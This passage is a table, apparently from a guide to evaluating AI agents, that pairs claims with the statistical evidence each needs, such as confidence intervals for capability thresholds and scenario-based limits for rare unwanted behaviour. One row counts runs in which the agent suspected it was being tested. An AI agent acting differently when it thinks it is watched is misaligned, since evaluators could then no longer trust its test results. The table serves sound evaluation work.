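| The agent has crossed a capability threshold | A threshold that states the success rate, the number of attempts and the kind of world; a 95% interval entirely above that rate |
| The agent has not crossed it | The same threshold, with the whole interval below it; if the interval includes the threshold, the precautions apply until further tests settle the matter |
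| An unwanted behaviour is rare | Many different scenarios, with the limit calculated from scenarios rather than runs; runs long enough for the behaviour to occur; a count of runs in which the agent suspected a test or met only a practical obstacle |
| A game result applies outside the game | Evidence from many models that scores in the game predict performance on the real task |
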